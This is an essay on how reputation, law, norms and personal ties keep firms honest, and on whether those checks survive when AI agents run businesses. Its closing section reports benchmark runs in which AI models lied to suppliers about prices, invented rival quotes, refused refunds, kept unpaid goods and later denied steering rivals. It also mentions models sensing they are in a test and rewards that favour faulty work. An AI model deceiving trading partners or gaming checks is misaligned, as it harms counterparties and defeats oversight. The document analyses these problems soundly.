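Kreps also used the idea to explain corporate culture. Contracts can't cover every situation, so customers want to know how a firm will behave when something unexpected happens. A hotel might have a simple rule that any guest with a problem gets a better room. Guests can see whether the staff follow it, and new employees can learn it from experienced ones. The hotel then has a reputation for following the rule, whoever is at the desk.

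The yoga clothing company Lululemon seems to have had a reputation of this kind. In 2013 it recalled trousers because the fabric was see-through. The economist Thomas Noe points out that neither the old factory managers nor their replacements had any reputation with customers or Wall Street. Lululemon had lost its reputation for effective quality controls, and the board tried to restore confidence by reforming them.

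Kreps's solution depends on customers continuing to trust the name. If they expect the next owner to cheat, nobody will pay for the name, and the present owner has no reason to protect it. Customers also have to discover any cheating by the present owner before the name is sold, or the next owner will bear the loss.

A more serious problem is that customers may not notice the sale. A careless plumber could buy a respected business and keep its van and telephone number, and callers would go on trusting the name because of the previous owner's work. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which customers can't see when a name changes hands. The model has no stable outcome in which only good firms buy good names, because a good name would then prove that a firm was good, and bad firms would want to buy one too.

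This market imposes some discipline. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. But Filipovich (2000) found in several model economies that being able to sell a name doesn't raise average quality and may even make things worse.

If customers saw every sale and stopped trusting a name whenever it changed hands, a retiring owner would have nothing to sell and the last-deal problem would return. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) describe a market where this doesn't happen, because customers who see a new owner take over still believe that he is as good as the old one. These conclusions depend heavily on each model's assumptions, and none of the models measures how often people buy good names to exploit them. The danger is that somebody who could make $3 million by abusing a $2.1 million name would be willing to outbid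 an honest buyer.

### Other people's money

Kreps's owner protects her firm's name because she gets the money when she sells it. Most employees of a large company own too little of it for that to matter. Smith made a similar objection to joint-stock companies in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he wrote that their directors were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own". He didn't expect them to watch over it as anxiously as partners in a private firm watch over theirs, and he predicted "negligence and profusion".

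Smith's harshest example was the East India Company, whose officials in Bengal hoped to make a fortune and go home. Once an official had left with his money, Smith wrote, an earthquake could swallow the whole country and it would be "perfectly indifferent" to his interest. The company was more than a century old and expected to continue, but each official would eventually leave. A firm's long future keeps its staff honest only if the firm can make them care about that future, for instance through promotion, pensions or the threat of dismissal.

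Smith thought joint-stock companies could succeed in banking, insurance, canals and water supply, because managers could reduce the work to a routine. He worried mainly about waste rather than fraud against customers, and separating owners from managers may even reduce fraud. Business Record's *University Research* describes theoretical and experimental research on company reputations in which firms with separate owners and managers could support a long-run reputation better than firms run by their owners. A likely reason is that a manager on a fixed salary doesn't pocket what the firm saves by cheating. If so, a bonus based on this year's profit would remove the advantage.

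The researchers also found that firms cheated more when they knew they could repair their reputation by reforming, and that the problem was worse in owner-managed firms. Lululemon's reforms may have been sincere, but firms have less to fear from getting caught if customers always forgive those that announce new controls.

### "You can't ask a man to eat paper"

The best-known study of how firms deal with each other is Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay, a law professor in Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and found that they often ignored contract law.

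Many of the firms had no complete contract. A buyer would send an order with its own terms in small print on the back, and the seller would reply with a form that contained different ones. Clerks checked the price and the goods on the front and filed both forms away. One packaging manufacturer went through its orders for sample days in four years and found that 60% to 75% had no agreed terms or no binding contract. The firm was taking a real risk, since it printed each customer's design on the packaging and couldn't sell it to anyone else.

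Businessmen also tended not to invoke the contract when something went wrong. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid for major expenses such as scrapped steel. The law would have made them pay the seller's lost profit too. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One, who sold paper, explained that "you can't ask a man to eat paper" when he has no use for it. Lawsuits were rare, and only about 5% of the civil cases filed in federal courts in 1961 concerned private contracts.

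Economists now call such arrangements relational contracts, which are informal agreements that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship rather than because a court would enforce them. Peter Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, describes Macaulay's article as the foundation of modern work on the subject.

Macaulay found many reasons firms could manage without the law. Some came from personal ties, but others depended on money or records and would have worked between strangers.

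| Personal ties | Money and records |
|---|---|
| Salesmen dislike facing angry customers, so they press the factory to deliver | Buyers hold back payment until they are satisfied |
| A salesman and a purchasing agent may have dealt with each other for 5 to 25 years | Buyers split their orders so that they can manage if one supplier fails |
| Purchasing agents and salesmen gossip about firms that let them down | Some buyers grade their suppliers on "report cards" |
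| Top executives may belong to the same country club | Credit agencies report customers who pay late |

Most products could also be tested, which left little room for honest disagreement about quality. Macaulay couldn't say how much each of these factors mattered, and he warned that his sample might be badly biased. The businessmen also had a reason to exaggerate their own decency when talking to a professor, but they had less reason to invent the cancelled orders, which cost them money.

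Macaulay mentions two norms that businessmen widely accepted. They should honour their commitments, and they should make a good product and stand behind it. Both norms might survive in a firm whose staff never met a customer, but a friendship between a salesman and a purchasing agent wouldn't.

These friendships also served the employees at their employers' expense, so two people could trust each other while one of them let his own firm down. Salesmen gave purchasing agents dinners and Christmas presents, hoping to make a sale. When a seller's engineers had been especially helpful, the buyer's engineers might return the favour by writing specifications that only that seller could meet, which left their own company with no choice of supplier.

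Personal ties mattered much less once a relationship had ended. In the most common contract case to reach the appeal courts, a dealer, often a car dealer, sued a manufacturer that had cancelled his franchise. He had lost most of his business and had no friendly relations left to protect, so he had little reason not to sue.

Contracts seem to matter more in some newer businesses. Bozovic and Hadfield later repeated Macaulay's approach with a small group of firms and also found that they enforced most agreements informally. But these firms tailored their contracts to each deal, studied them when problems came up and often amended them with legal advice. A contract can evidently help two firms agree on what each owes the other, even if neither intends to sue.

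### Friends and strangers in the dress trade

In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), the sociologist Mark Granovetter turned observations like Macaulay's into a general argument. He rejects two common explanations of honesty in business. The first is that clever contracts and incentives make cheating unprofitable. He thinks that if people relied on these alone, they would keep finding new ways around them. The second is that people have good morals. This may explain why someone leaves a tip in a roadside restaurant far from home, but he doubts that such morals would survive if honesty cost a lot of money.

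Granovetter argues that trust in business comes mainly from personal relationships. A buyer learns something from a supplier's general reputation, more from a friend who has dealt with him, and most from dealing with him herself. Over time, buyer and supplier may also come to expect loyalty from each other for its own sake, much as Durkheim thought that exchange creates duties nobody planned. Granovetter agrees that part of this trust is self-interest, because people in a continuing relationship want more business. His article relies mostly on other people's evidence, including Macaulay's, so it can't show how much friendship adds beyond self-interest.

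For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), Brian Uzzi spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 clothing firms in New York. Manufacturers in this trade hire contractors to do the cutting and sewing. There were hundreds of contractors and switching between them was easy, so the trade looked like a good place to find textbook competition.

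Many deals were what the interviewees called "one-shot deals". They contrasted these with "special" relationships, in which firms told each other about next season's likely bestsellers and solved problems together. One manufacturer described sending out fabric for 500 garments and getting only 480 back. The contractor or the trucker might have stolen the other 20, or the first shipment might have been short. The manufacturer had no way to tell, which was why he thought trust was so important.

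These relationships usually began through other people. A businessman called Norman, for example, asked a friend to help Diana, whom the friend hardly knew. The friend cut her fabric for 40 cents a garment when the work was worth 80, without a contract or any promise of future orders. General reputation was surprisingly little help in choosing partners, because firms came and went quickly and people told contradictory stories. One interviewee said manufacturers could play "hit-and-run" for years before they became known for it.

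Uzzi's most important case involved a manufacturer who was moving all his production to Asia. He visited his close contractors nine months ahead to warn them, although they might have responded by neglecting his orders or immediately looking for other customers. One contractor told Uzzi separately that he kept up his quality in return for this trust, and that he wasn't worried about his reputation because other firms would have blamed the manufacturer for leaving. Fear of losing future business is a poor explanation for either man's behaviour, because both knew they would do no business together after the move. This kind of behaviour would distinguish character from conduct, but this is only one case, and it relies on what the two men said about their own motives.

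The manufacturer did not warn his arm's-length contractors, who were also about to lose his business. Years of trade had made him considerate towards his friends, but apparently not towards everyone he traded with.

Uzzi then used union records to study which of 484 contractors went out of business in 1991. About a quarter did. In his statistical model, contractors who spread their work over many manufacturers had a 27% chance of failing, compared with 14% for those who concentrated it on a few. Uzzi took concentration as a sign of close ties, as his interviewees did. But a contractor with one large customer might also survive because the orders are steady, or might have won those orders because he was already reliable. Uzzi controlled for firms' age and size, which helps, but he acknowledges that the figures alone can't show which came first.

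Close ties also had drawbacks. Contractors did best when the manufacturers they worked for had a mixture of close and distant suppliers, perhaps because firms in a closed circle get little news from outside. Strong feelings between partners could also turn hostile. One chief executive said that a close contractor whom you cheated would "stay in business just long enough to get even".

Granovetter points out that personal trust can also help people cheat, since a large fraud usually needs several people who trust each other. At one chemical plant he describes, department heads who had warning of surprise audits helped each other hide spare parts in basements and pits, and cooperated better at this than in their official work. Replacing such friendships with impersonal rules might make a firm less flexible but more honest.

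### Photographs on the clubroom wall

Diamond dealers have built a system that combines personal ties with formal rules. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (roughly, "luck and a blessing"). They had to take any dispute to the club's own arbitrators. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, the club posted the decision in the clubroom with his photograph and sent it to the other diamond exchanges around the world, which would also enforce it.

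The diamond trade suits such a system because dealers often buy on credit. A court in New York might take up to three years to decide a case, and a dealer waiting that long for his money could fail to pay his own debts and lose his reputation.

The photograph was much more painful because the dealers belonged to the same community. Most were Jewish, many of them Orthodox, and the club had a synagogue and kosher restaurants. Its committees visited sick members, and families could go on holiday together when the exchange was closed. The arbitrators sometimes took a member who refused to pay to a rabbinical court, which could exclude him from the Jewish community. According to Bernstein, a dealer who broke a promise could suffer guilt and a loss of self-esteem as well as lost business.

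She thought the loss of business mattered more. Dealers obeyed the arbitrators mainly to protect their reputations, and in her view the private rules lasted because following them served the dealers' interests. She also saw the trade moving from a close community towards one that relied on information technology to spread news about dealers.

Later events leave it unclear whether that could work. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded and that they have lost confidence in the arbitration system. The pressures on the trade described in Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* include cheaper workers in India and the decision of De Beers, the dominant diamond company, to sell directly to consumers. These changes both weakened the old community and threatened the merchants' future profits. Either effect could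 have damaged trust, so we can't tell from the decline whether the community or the profits had mattered more.

According to Bernstein, the American cotton industry has run its own legal system since the mid-1800s, with known rules and written decisions that firms obey promptly. Merchants and mills still try to settle disputes themselves first. When a firm misbehaves, its partner may stop dealing with it for a while or spread "a little negative gossip", and Bernstein finds that they then go back to cooperating. A newcomer who knew nobody in the trade could understand the written decisions, but would probably need more experience of the people involved to judge how much gossip a late delivery deserves and when to forgive it.

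### Bankers and coins

A firm's culture may also make its people less honest. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could earn them $20. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work at the bank and the others about everyday matters such as watching television.

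Bankers who had been thinking about television reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, about what honest players would report. Those who had been thinking about their job reported winning 58.2%, as if they had lied about 16% of their losing tosses. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect. The result suggests that a person can follow different norms at home and at work, even when nobody is watching.

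The effect was small, at about two thirds of a toss per person, and it came from one bank. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 768 bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found that reminding the employees of their job didn't make them significantly more dishonest (*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, 2019). Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a bad culture may refuse to take part in such research. That is a reasonable objection, but it doesn't support a claim about bankers in general. At most, some banks may have a culture that encourages cheating.

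### The name, the contracts and the record

If two firms kept trading after losing every personal tie between them and every employee who might feel ashamed of breaking a promise, each would still have a name to protect. Kreps's argument would apply as long as whoever controlled the firm's behaviour lost money when the name lost value. Customers would still need a way to notice when the name had a new owner, or when the existing owner had changed how the firm worked.

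Firms run by AI would also have contracts, but many of the contracts Macaulay studied in Wisconsin were full of gaps that people filled by telephone. Firms that could no longer do this would need more complete contracts or a trusted arbitrator. They might also hold each other to the exact terms. A buyer who cancelled an order for paper would then owe the seller's lost profit, which is closer to Montesquieu's "exact justice" than to the tolerance Macaulay found.

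The record of past deals might be more accurate than gossip, and an outsider without friends in the trade could use it to win business. It would also be harder to favour a supplier in return for a Christmas present. But how reliable a record is depends on the checks behind it. A manufacturer could see from it that he sent out fabric for 500 dresses and got 480 dresses back, but still not know whether the contractor had stolen the other 20.

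## Which of these mechanisms would a firm run by AI keep?

Imagine a small factory that sells a million steel bolts a year to a tractor company at a profit of ten cents each, or $100,000. The bolts have to spend several hours in a furnace to harden, and the factory could save 20 cents a bolt, or $200,000 a year, by taking them out early. Soft bolts pass the tractor company's checks on delivery and don't start to crack until a year later.

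Suppose first that people run the factory. If the tractor company is sure to trace the cracks to the factory and take its business elsewhere, a year of cheating costs the owner future profits worth about $2 million at 5% interest, ten times what she gains. She has other reasons to be honest. A soft bolt could injure a driver, who might sue. The furnace operator could refuse to take the bolts out early, or tell somebody. The salesman has had lunch with the tractor company's purchasing agent every month for 15 years and would hate having to explain himself. And the owner may think that cheating is wrong.

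Suppose the owner replaces all her staff with AI agents, moves abroad and looks at the profit figures once a month. The temptation is the same as before, but the agents now buy the steel, set the furnace, sign the quality certificates and negotiate with the tractor company, which has also handed its purchasing to AI.

Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, complains that researchers tend to compare AI agents with an ideal decision-maker instead of with the people they would replace. Here, it is fair to compare a firm run by AI with an ordinary factory, where people are sometimes lazy, frightened or short of cash.

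| Mechanism | What it needs | What the AI-run factory has | Possible support or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for reputation | Foresight, a lasting name, news that reaches customers | Foresight, but perhaps a disposable name | Registered identities, records that nobody can alter |
| Fear of the law | Somebody to sue who has something to lose | A distant owner who may not have known | Compulsory insurance, assets that a court can seize |
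| Internalised norms | Rules that hold when nobody is watching | Norms from training, of uncertain strength | Tests, and notice when the model changes |
| Sympathy and shame | Feelings about the victim and about exposure | Unknown | Outside inspectors who can stop production |
| Knowledge of other peoples | Contact that weakens prejudice | Very wide reading | Nothing obvious for the people who stop trading |
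| Personal ties | Time together and exchanged favours | A memory of past deals | Fuller contracts, arbitration |
| Mutual need | A loss for each side if the other walks away | Plenty with other firms, perhaps little with people | Ownership, taxes, votes |

### Fear for its reputation

Reputation is the easiest mechanism to transfer, because weighing a gain against a loss doesn't require feelings. An agent may even do it more reliably than an owner who urgently needs cash. AI might also reduce a problem that worried Adam Smith, that directors are careless with other people's money. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle design an agent with no inclination to shirk.

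But the agent has to look far enough ahead. If the owner tells it to maximise this year's profit, soft bolts earn $200,000 and cost nothing, because the lost orders fall in later years. A human manager with an annual bonus has much the same incentive, though she may worry about her next job. Hadfield and Koh add that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising, whatever its instructions.

The factory's name also has to be hard to replace. If the owner could close the business, reopen under another name and win back as many orders within about two years, she would gain by cheating. Bans alone don't prevent this, because a person banned from a platform for an agent's misbehavior can open more accounts, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?*. A new company would normally have to hire and train people, but Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) point out in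 *Beyond the Sum* that owners can copy AI agents perfectly and start or stop them at will. The new bolt company could therefore have the old one's entire management the same day. It would still need a furnace, which is expensive and hard to hide. A firm that sells only software or advice needs no comparable equipment, so it could reopen under a new name more easily.

Shahidi and colleagues discuss two kinds of remedy. A platform can admit only traders it has checked, or an open market can require proof of identity, perhaps with an iris scan, and attach credentials and a reputation to that identity. Rothschild prefers open markets because he expects them to spread the gains more widely, but he concedes that closed platforms are common because they are less risky. Either would work for the tractor company, as long as the owner of a disgraced factory couldn't return under a new identity.

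Good records could make the AI-run factory safer than the old one. If the furnace sent its temperature log straight to the tractor company, an AI agent there could spot a short run within a day, and the gain from cheating would fall from $200,000 to about $550. The old factory could have sent its logs too, but a person would have had to read them.

The log helps only if the factory can't rewrite it. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which players can manipulate their records. Cooperation always breaks down when the players are long-lived, but sometimes survives when they last for a moderate time. A long future usually keeps a trader honest, but this result suggests that an AI-run firm may not behave well just because it never has to retire. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records to each other. If they could, a careless agent could buy a good record,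 like the careless plumber who buys a respected name.

AI agents might be able to read each other's programs before they deal, which people can't do. Even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players can safely cooperate if each submits a program that cooperates only when the other program is identical. The tractor company can't use this method directly, because a language model has hundreds of billions of parameters and nobody can search them for an intention to cheat. It could instead give a copy of the factory's agent the same choice a thousand times in a simulation. Finding no cheating would be only moderately reassuring, because newer models often infer that they may be in a test, although Hadfield and Koh assumed in 2025 that agents would be unable to tell a laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future.

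### Fear of the law

A driver hurt by a soft bolt isn't the factory's customer, so he depends on the law. He could sue the company for selling a defective product, whether a person or an AI set the furnace. It is harder to decide who should answer for the choice of setting.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold someone liable for what an AI agent does. One is to register every agent to a person or company that is accountable for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people responsible for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an owner who said only "run the factory at a profit" might claim that she never foresaw soft bolts. The other is to treat the agent like a corporation, which can sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

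*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tries to combine the two by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI agents would run. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, so a victim could always trace it to the owners. This would need some new law, since Delaware's company statute, for example, requires human directors.

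They think tracing the owners isn't enough. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company should sometimes pay, but the employee knew the plan and could have stopped it without losing anything. The agent that sets the furnace is in a similar position, so they want the law to give it incentives too.

To do that, a court has to know which agent it is dealing with. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either one prospers, punishing only one deters neither. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. Shutting down the agent that set the furnace may achieve nothing if another copy with the same goals is running the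 factory next door.

The A-corp would deal with this by holding the computing power and funds that agents need, whatever their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to guard these resources, share control only with agents whose goals match theirs, and avoid expensive lawsuits, even if none of them cares about the law. A-corps that choose their agents badly would waste their resources and disappear.

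The proposal is ingenious, but a firm can lose only what it has. If the owner withdraws the profits every month and leaves $80,000 in the company, liability for a $3 million injury deters the firm no more than liability for an $80,000 one. Compulsory insurance would help, especially if the insurer insisted on seeing the furnace logs. The proposal also assumes that agents have fairly stable goals that a fine would frustrate, and Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. And if most soft bolts escape detection, honest firms may run out of money first.

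The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent crime by making agents' actions traceable. Their reply seems right as long as each A-corp has enough capital or insurance. A ban on the legal form wouldn't stop owners from letting AI make the decisions while a human is nominally in charge.

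### Norms that come from training

If nobody will trace the cracks to their source, the driver's safety depends on the norms of whoever sets the furnace. An AI agent may well have picked up some of these norms from human writing, just as a schoolteacher in a trading town can pick them up without ever selling anything. Its developers usually also train it to be honest. Such an agent could start in business with norms that a young merchant takes years to acquire.

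These norms might also last longer than a person's. Ziegler's participants put a lower price on a donation after an afternoon of trading, but a model whose parameters stay fixed starts every sale with the same training.

Developers can't be sure which rule a model has learned. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which it may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. Similarly, a model that has learned not to lie to customers might conclude that it needn't mention the furnace. Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests, but faulty work can pass a test, as the soft bolts do. Arbel and colleagues think these rewards leave models inclined to pursue goals as well as able to.

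Trading doesn't change the character of a model with fixed parameters. If the owner retrains the model on the factory's results, trade does shape it, but by rewarding whatever made money. Selling soft bolts looks like a $200,000 success for the first year, so retraining on that year's results would reward it. A human manager could draw the same lesson from those results, but she also has family and friends who disapprove of cheating.

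An owner can also replace the model overnight while the factory keeps its name. Customers would then go on trusting the factory because of the old model's character. People change too, but an entire workforce rarely changes its principles all at once.

Splitting orders between suppliers, as Macaulay's buyers did, is also less useful when the suppliers run on copies of one model. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cheating this year. If they decide independently, the chance that both cheat is 1%. If both run on the same model with similar instructions, it could be close to 10%, in which case the second supplier adds hardly any protection. Hadfield and Koh argue that errors likewise don't cancel out when many firms rely on copies of one agent. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.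 But if the shared model is scrupulous, all the suppliers that run on it will be too.

### The people who could refuse

In the old factory, perhaps a dozen people would have known about the soft bolts. Suppose the tractor company had only a 5% chance of tracing the cracks on its own. The owner's expected loss would then be $100,000, half of what she gained, so cheating would pay. But if each of the 12 employees also had a 5% chance of telling somebody, the chance that at least one did would be 46%. The total risk of discovery would rise to about 49% and the expected loss to nearly $1 million, so cheating would no longer pay, even if none of the employees was especially brave.

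The 46% figure assumes that people decide independently, but real colleagues often protect each other, as they did at Granovetter's chemical plant. Twelve copies of one model may still be much less likely to report the fraud. If they share a disposition to keep quiet, the chance that any of them reports it could be nearer to 5%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same loss in government. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A state that relied on AI for this work would lose that check.

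An AI agent could refuse too, if its developers trained it to. It might object more readily than the furnace operator would, because it has no mortgage and no foreman to fear. But the owner chooses the agent, and an owner who planned to cheat would look for one that obeyed. Developers release some models that anyone can download and modify.

The furnace operator might speak up because he pictures the driver's injury, or because he couldn't face his family if the story came out. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything like sympathy or shame, but an agent could protect the driver without them if it reliably acted as though his injury mattered. Until somebody can show that it does, it would be sensible to have a human inspector with the power to stop the furnace. She would need to test the bolts herself rather than rely on the agents' reports.

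Montesquieu hoped that contact with foreigners would cure prejudice. A model's training data describes far more customs than any Bordeaux merchant encountered, though the model may have absorbed some of the prejudices as well. But the people it replaces no longer have that contact. A salesman used to visit customers abroad and had to get along with them, whereas the owner now just sees a monthly figure. If dealing with strangers does make people more tolerant, they lose that benefit when software takes over the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to move at first towards judgement and looking after relationships, which would preserve some of the contact, but they expect agents to take over more of the work later.

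### Fewer lunches and thinner profits

The salesman's lunches helped the two firms be flexible. When the factory delivered late in March, the tractor company let it pass, and in May the factory worked through a weekend to fill a rush order. Nobody wrote this down. Hadfield and Koh explain that such relational contracts depend on shared norms to fill the gaps and on some way to compensate the other side later. Developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. A purchasing agent scored on punctual deliveries has no reason to forgive the late delivery in March, because a favour in May doesn't count towards its score. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need a form of record-keeping or money to settle such debts.

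Agents could also write down much more in advance. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make contracts cheaper to negotiate and enforce, so the two firms could agree on a price for every kind of lateness. Such contracts might replace much of what the lunches did.

But easier negotiation would also give firms less reason to stay with one supplier. A human purchasing agent sticks with a supplier partly because finding another one takes weeks. An AI agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can haggle with many suppliers at once and keep going for months. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. The market for bolts would move closer to perfect competition, where Hirschman thought few social ties could form.

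It would also make a good reputation less valuable. At a profit of ten cents a bolt, the factory's future profits are worth $2 million. If the tractor company's agent bargains that down to half a cent, they fall to $100,000, which is less than the factory can gain from a year of selling soft bolts. If the profit is below one cent a bolt, the factory gains by cheating even if it is certain to be caught. A purchasing agent that understood this would refuse to push the price too low, but one whose only goal was to cut costs would keep pushing.

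Shahidi and colleagues doubt that competition will become perfect. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences, and it didn't. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and agents that match products to individual tastes could help sellers charge more. Such matching could plausibly raise the price of houses or holidays, but less plausibly that of a standard bolt. Rothschild expects agents to make huge numbers of trades for less than a cent each, which would never be worth a person's time. A seller could skimp slightly on each trade without any person bothering to complain, so buyers' agents would have to complain instead.

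### Who would still need people?

Montesquieu thought that trade keeps the peace because each side needs the other. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without them. If AI replaces human work in one area after another, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

A firm can need people as workers, customers or investors. The bolt factory no longer needs workers, but it still needs customers. For now, its chain of customers ends with a farmer who will buy another make of tractor if the bolts keep snapping. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy with no humans in production or management, but where output is still valued at the prices people pay. Such an economy would continue to make what people with money want. McAllester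 asks whether the automated pursuit of that goal would remain safe as the economy evolved.

Now suppose the tractors go to an AI-run farm that grows crops for fuel. The fuel powers data centres, which sell computing to AI-run businesses, including the bolt factory. Every firm in this circle has customers to please and may be honest with them, but the people who live nearby are now third parties.

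Suppose the factory's waste is polluting a village well, and cleaning it up would cost $20,000 a year. If the villagers' own tractors use 40% of the bolts, they can threaten $40,000 of annual profit, which gives the factory a good reason to clean up. If they use only 1%, they can threaten just $1,000, so the factory makes more money by ignoring them, even though it is no crueller than before.

Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme version, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster. If nobody in the market can reliably tell them from ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on nobody finding a way to identify the mutants, though people would have every reason to look for one. But it shows that a market can remain active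 without serving people.

The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues comes from Davidson (2025), who accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own the factories. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who remain the customers. If AI systems do earn wages, cheap copying may push their wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson thinks AI systems that seek power, or a few people who use AI to take it, are much more likely dangers.

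Davidson is probably right that some humans would still be rich. But the bolt factory's owner lives abroad and doesn't drink from the well. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of people would own much capital, so few people besides those owners, and few in the village, have much reason to be reassured by his argument.

Investors may also be needed for longer than workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes an economy that machines can run from one that can also pay for its own upkeep and further progress with the income from capital and AI labour. Until an economy reaches the second stage, it depends on human savings. That gives savers some influence after workers have lost theirs, but again it helps people who have something to save.

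Taxes could spread the income more widely, and courts could protect the well. Both depend on a government that listens to people it may no longer need as workers or soldiers, which is why Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy and the state as parts of one problem. Somebody who loses her savings can recover if she can still earn a wage, but if she lives entirely on dividends or a state payment, she depends on the government to keep the money coming.

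In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, including human resistance. He expects people to organise and fight over AI well before it has made them unnecessary. History supports this expectation, and the villagers would surely protest before the well turned green. But they can strike only while the factory employs them and boycott it only while it sells them bolts, so they will never have more bargaining power than they do at the start.

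## How have AI agents behaved when they trade?

Researchers have watched many AI agents buy, sell and haggle. They usually give an agent real or simulated money, tell it to make more, and read its messages afterwards.

An agent that lies may have no scruples, may have worked out that nobody would check, or may believe it is doing what its owner wants. Comparing models and settings helps to separate these explanations. If two models get the same instructions and face the same suppliers, and only one lies, the cause is probably in the models and so in their training. If one model is honest in one setting and dishonest in another, the setting matters too.

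### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' main test, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a vending machine business. A model starts with a machine and $500 and tries to have the largest possible bank balance after a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some of the suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

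In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three new models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's AI company. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how all three lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

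In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. Human buyers bluff about rival offers too. But these were lies to a trading partner, and the doux commerce thesis is most likely to be right about how traders treat their trading partners.

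The table shows how five recent models did. The balances come from games each model played alone, but some of the behaviour comes from the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, ignored requests for refunds |
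| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

All five models had the same task, so the instructions and incentives can't easily explain why Sol lied and Astra didn't. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's training left the two with different dispositions. Astra, which earned the most of any model, may also have been so good at the rest of the job that it didn't need to bluff. A strict definition of lying will also miss some lies, possibly including some of Astra's.

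Astra's result shows that a model can do very well in this game without lying. The earlier GPT-5.5 was also "basically clean", according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and won its round of the Arena by charging less. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. With so few models, we can't tell whether honesty lowers earnings on average.

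Dispositions also change a lot from one version to the next. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later, as Futurism reported. In May, Andon Labs found no deception of this sort in Opus 4.8, but by the summer deception had returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". A supplier who had learned to trust a firm run by Opus 4.8 could have been lied to a few weeks later if the firm had switched to Fable 5.

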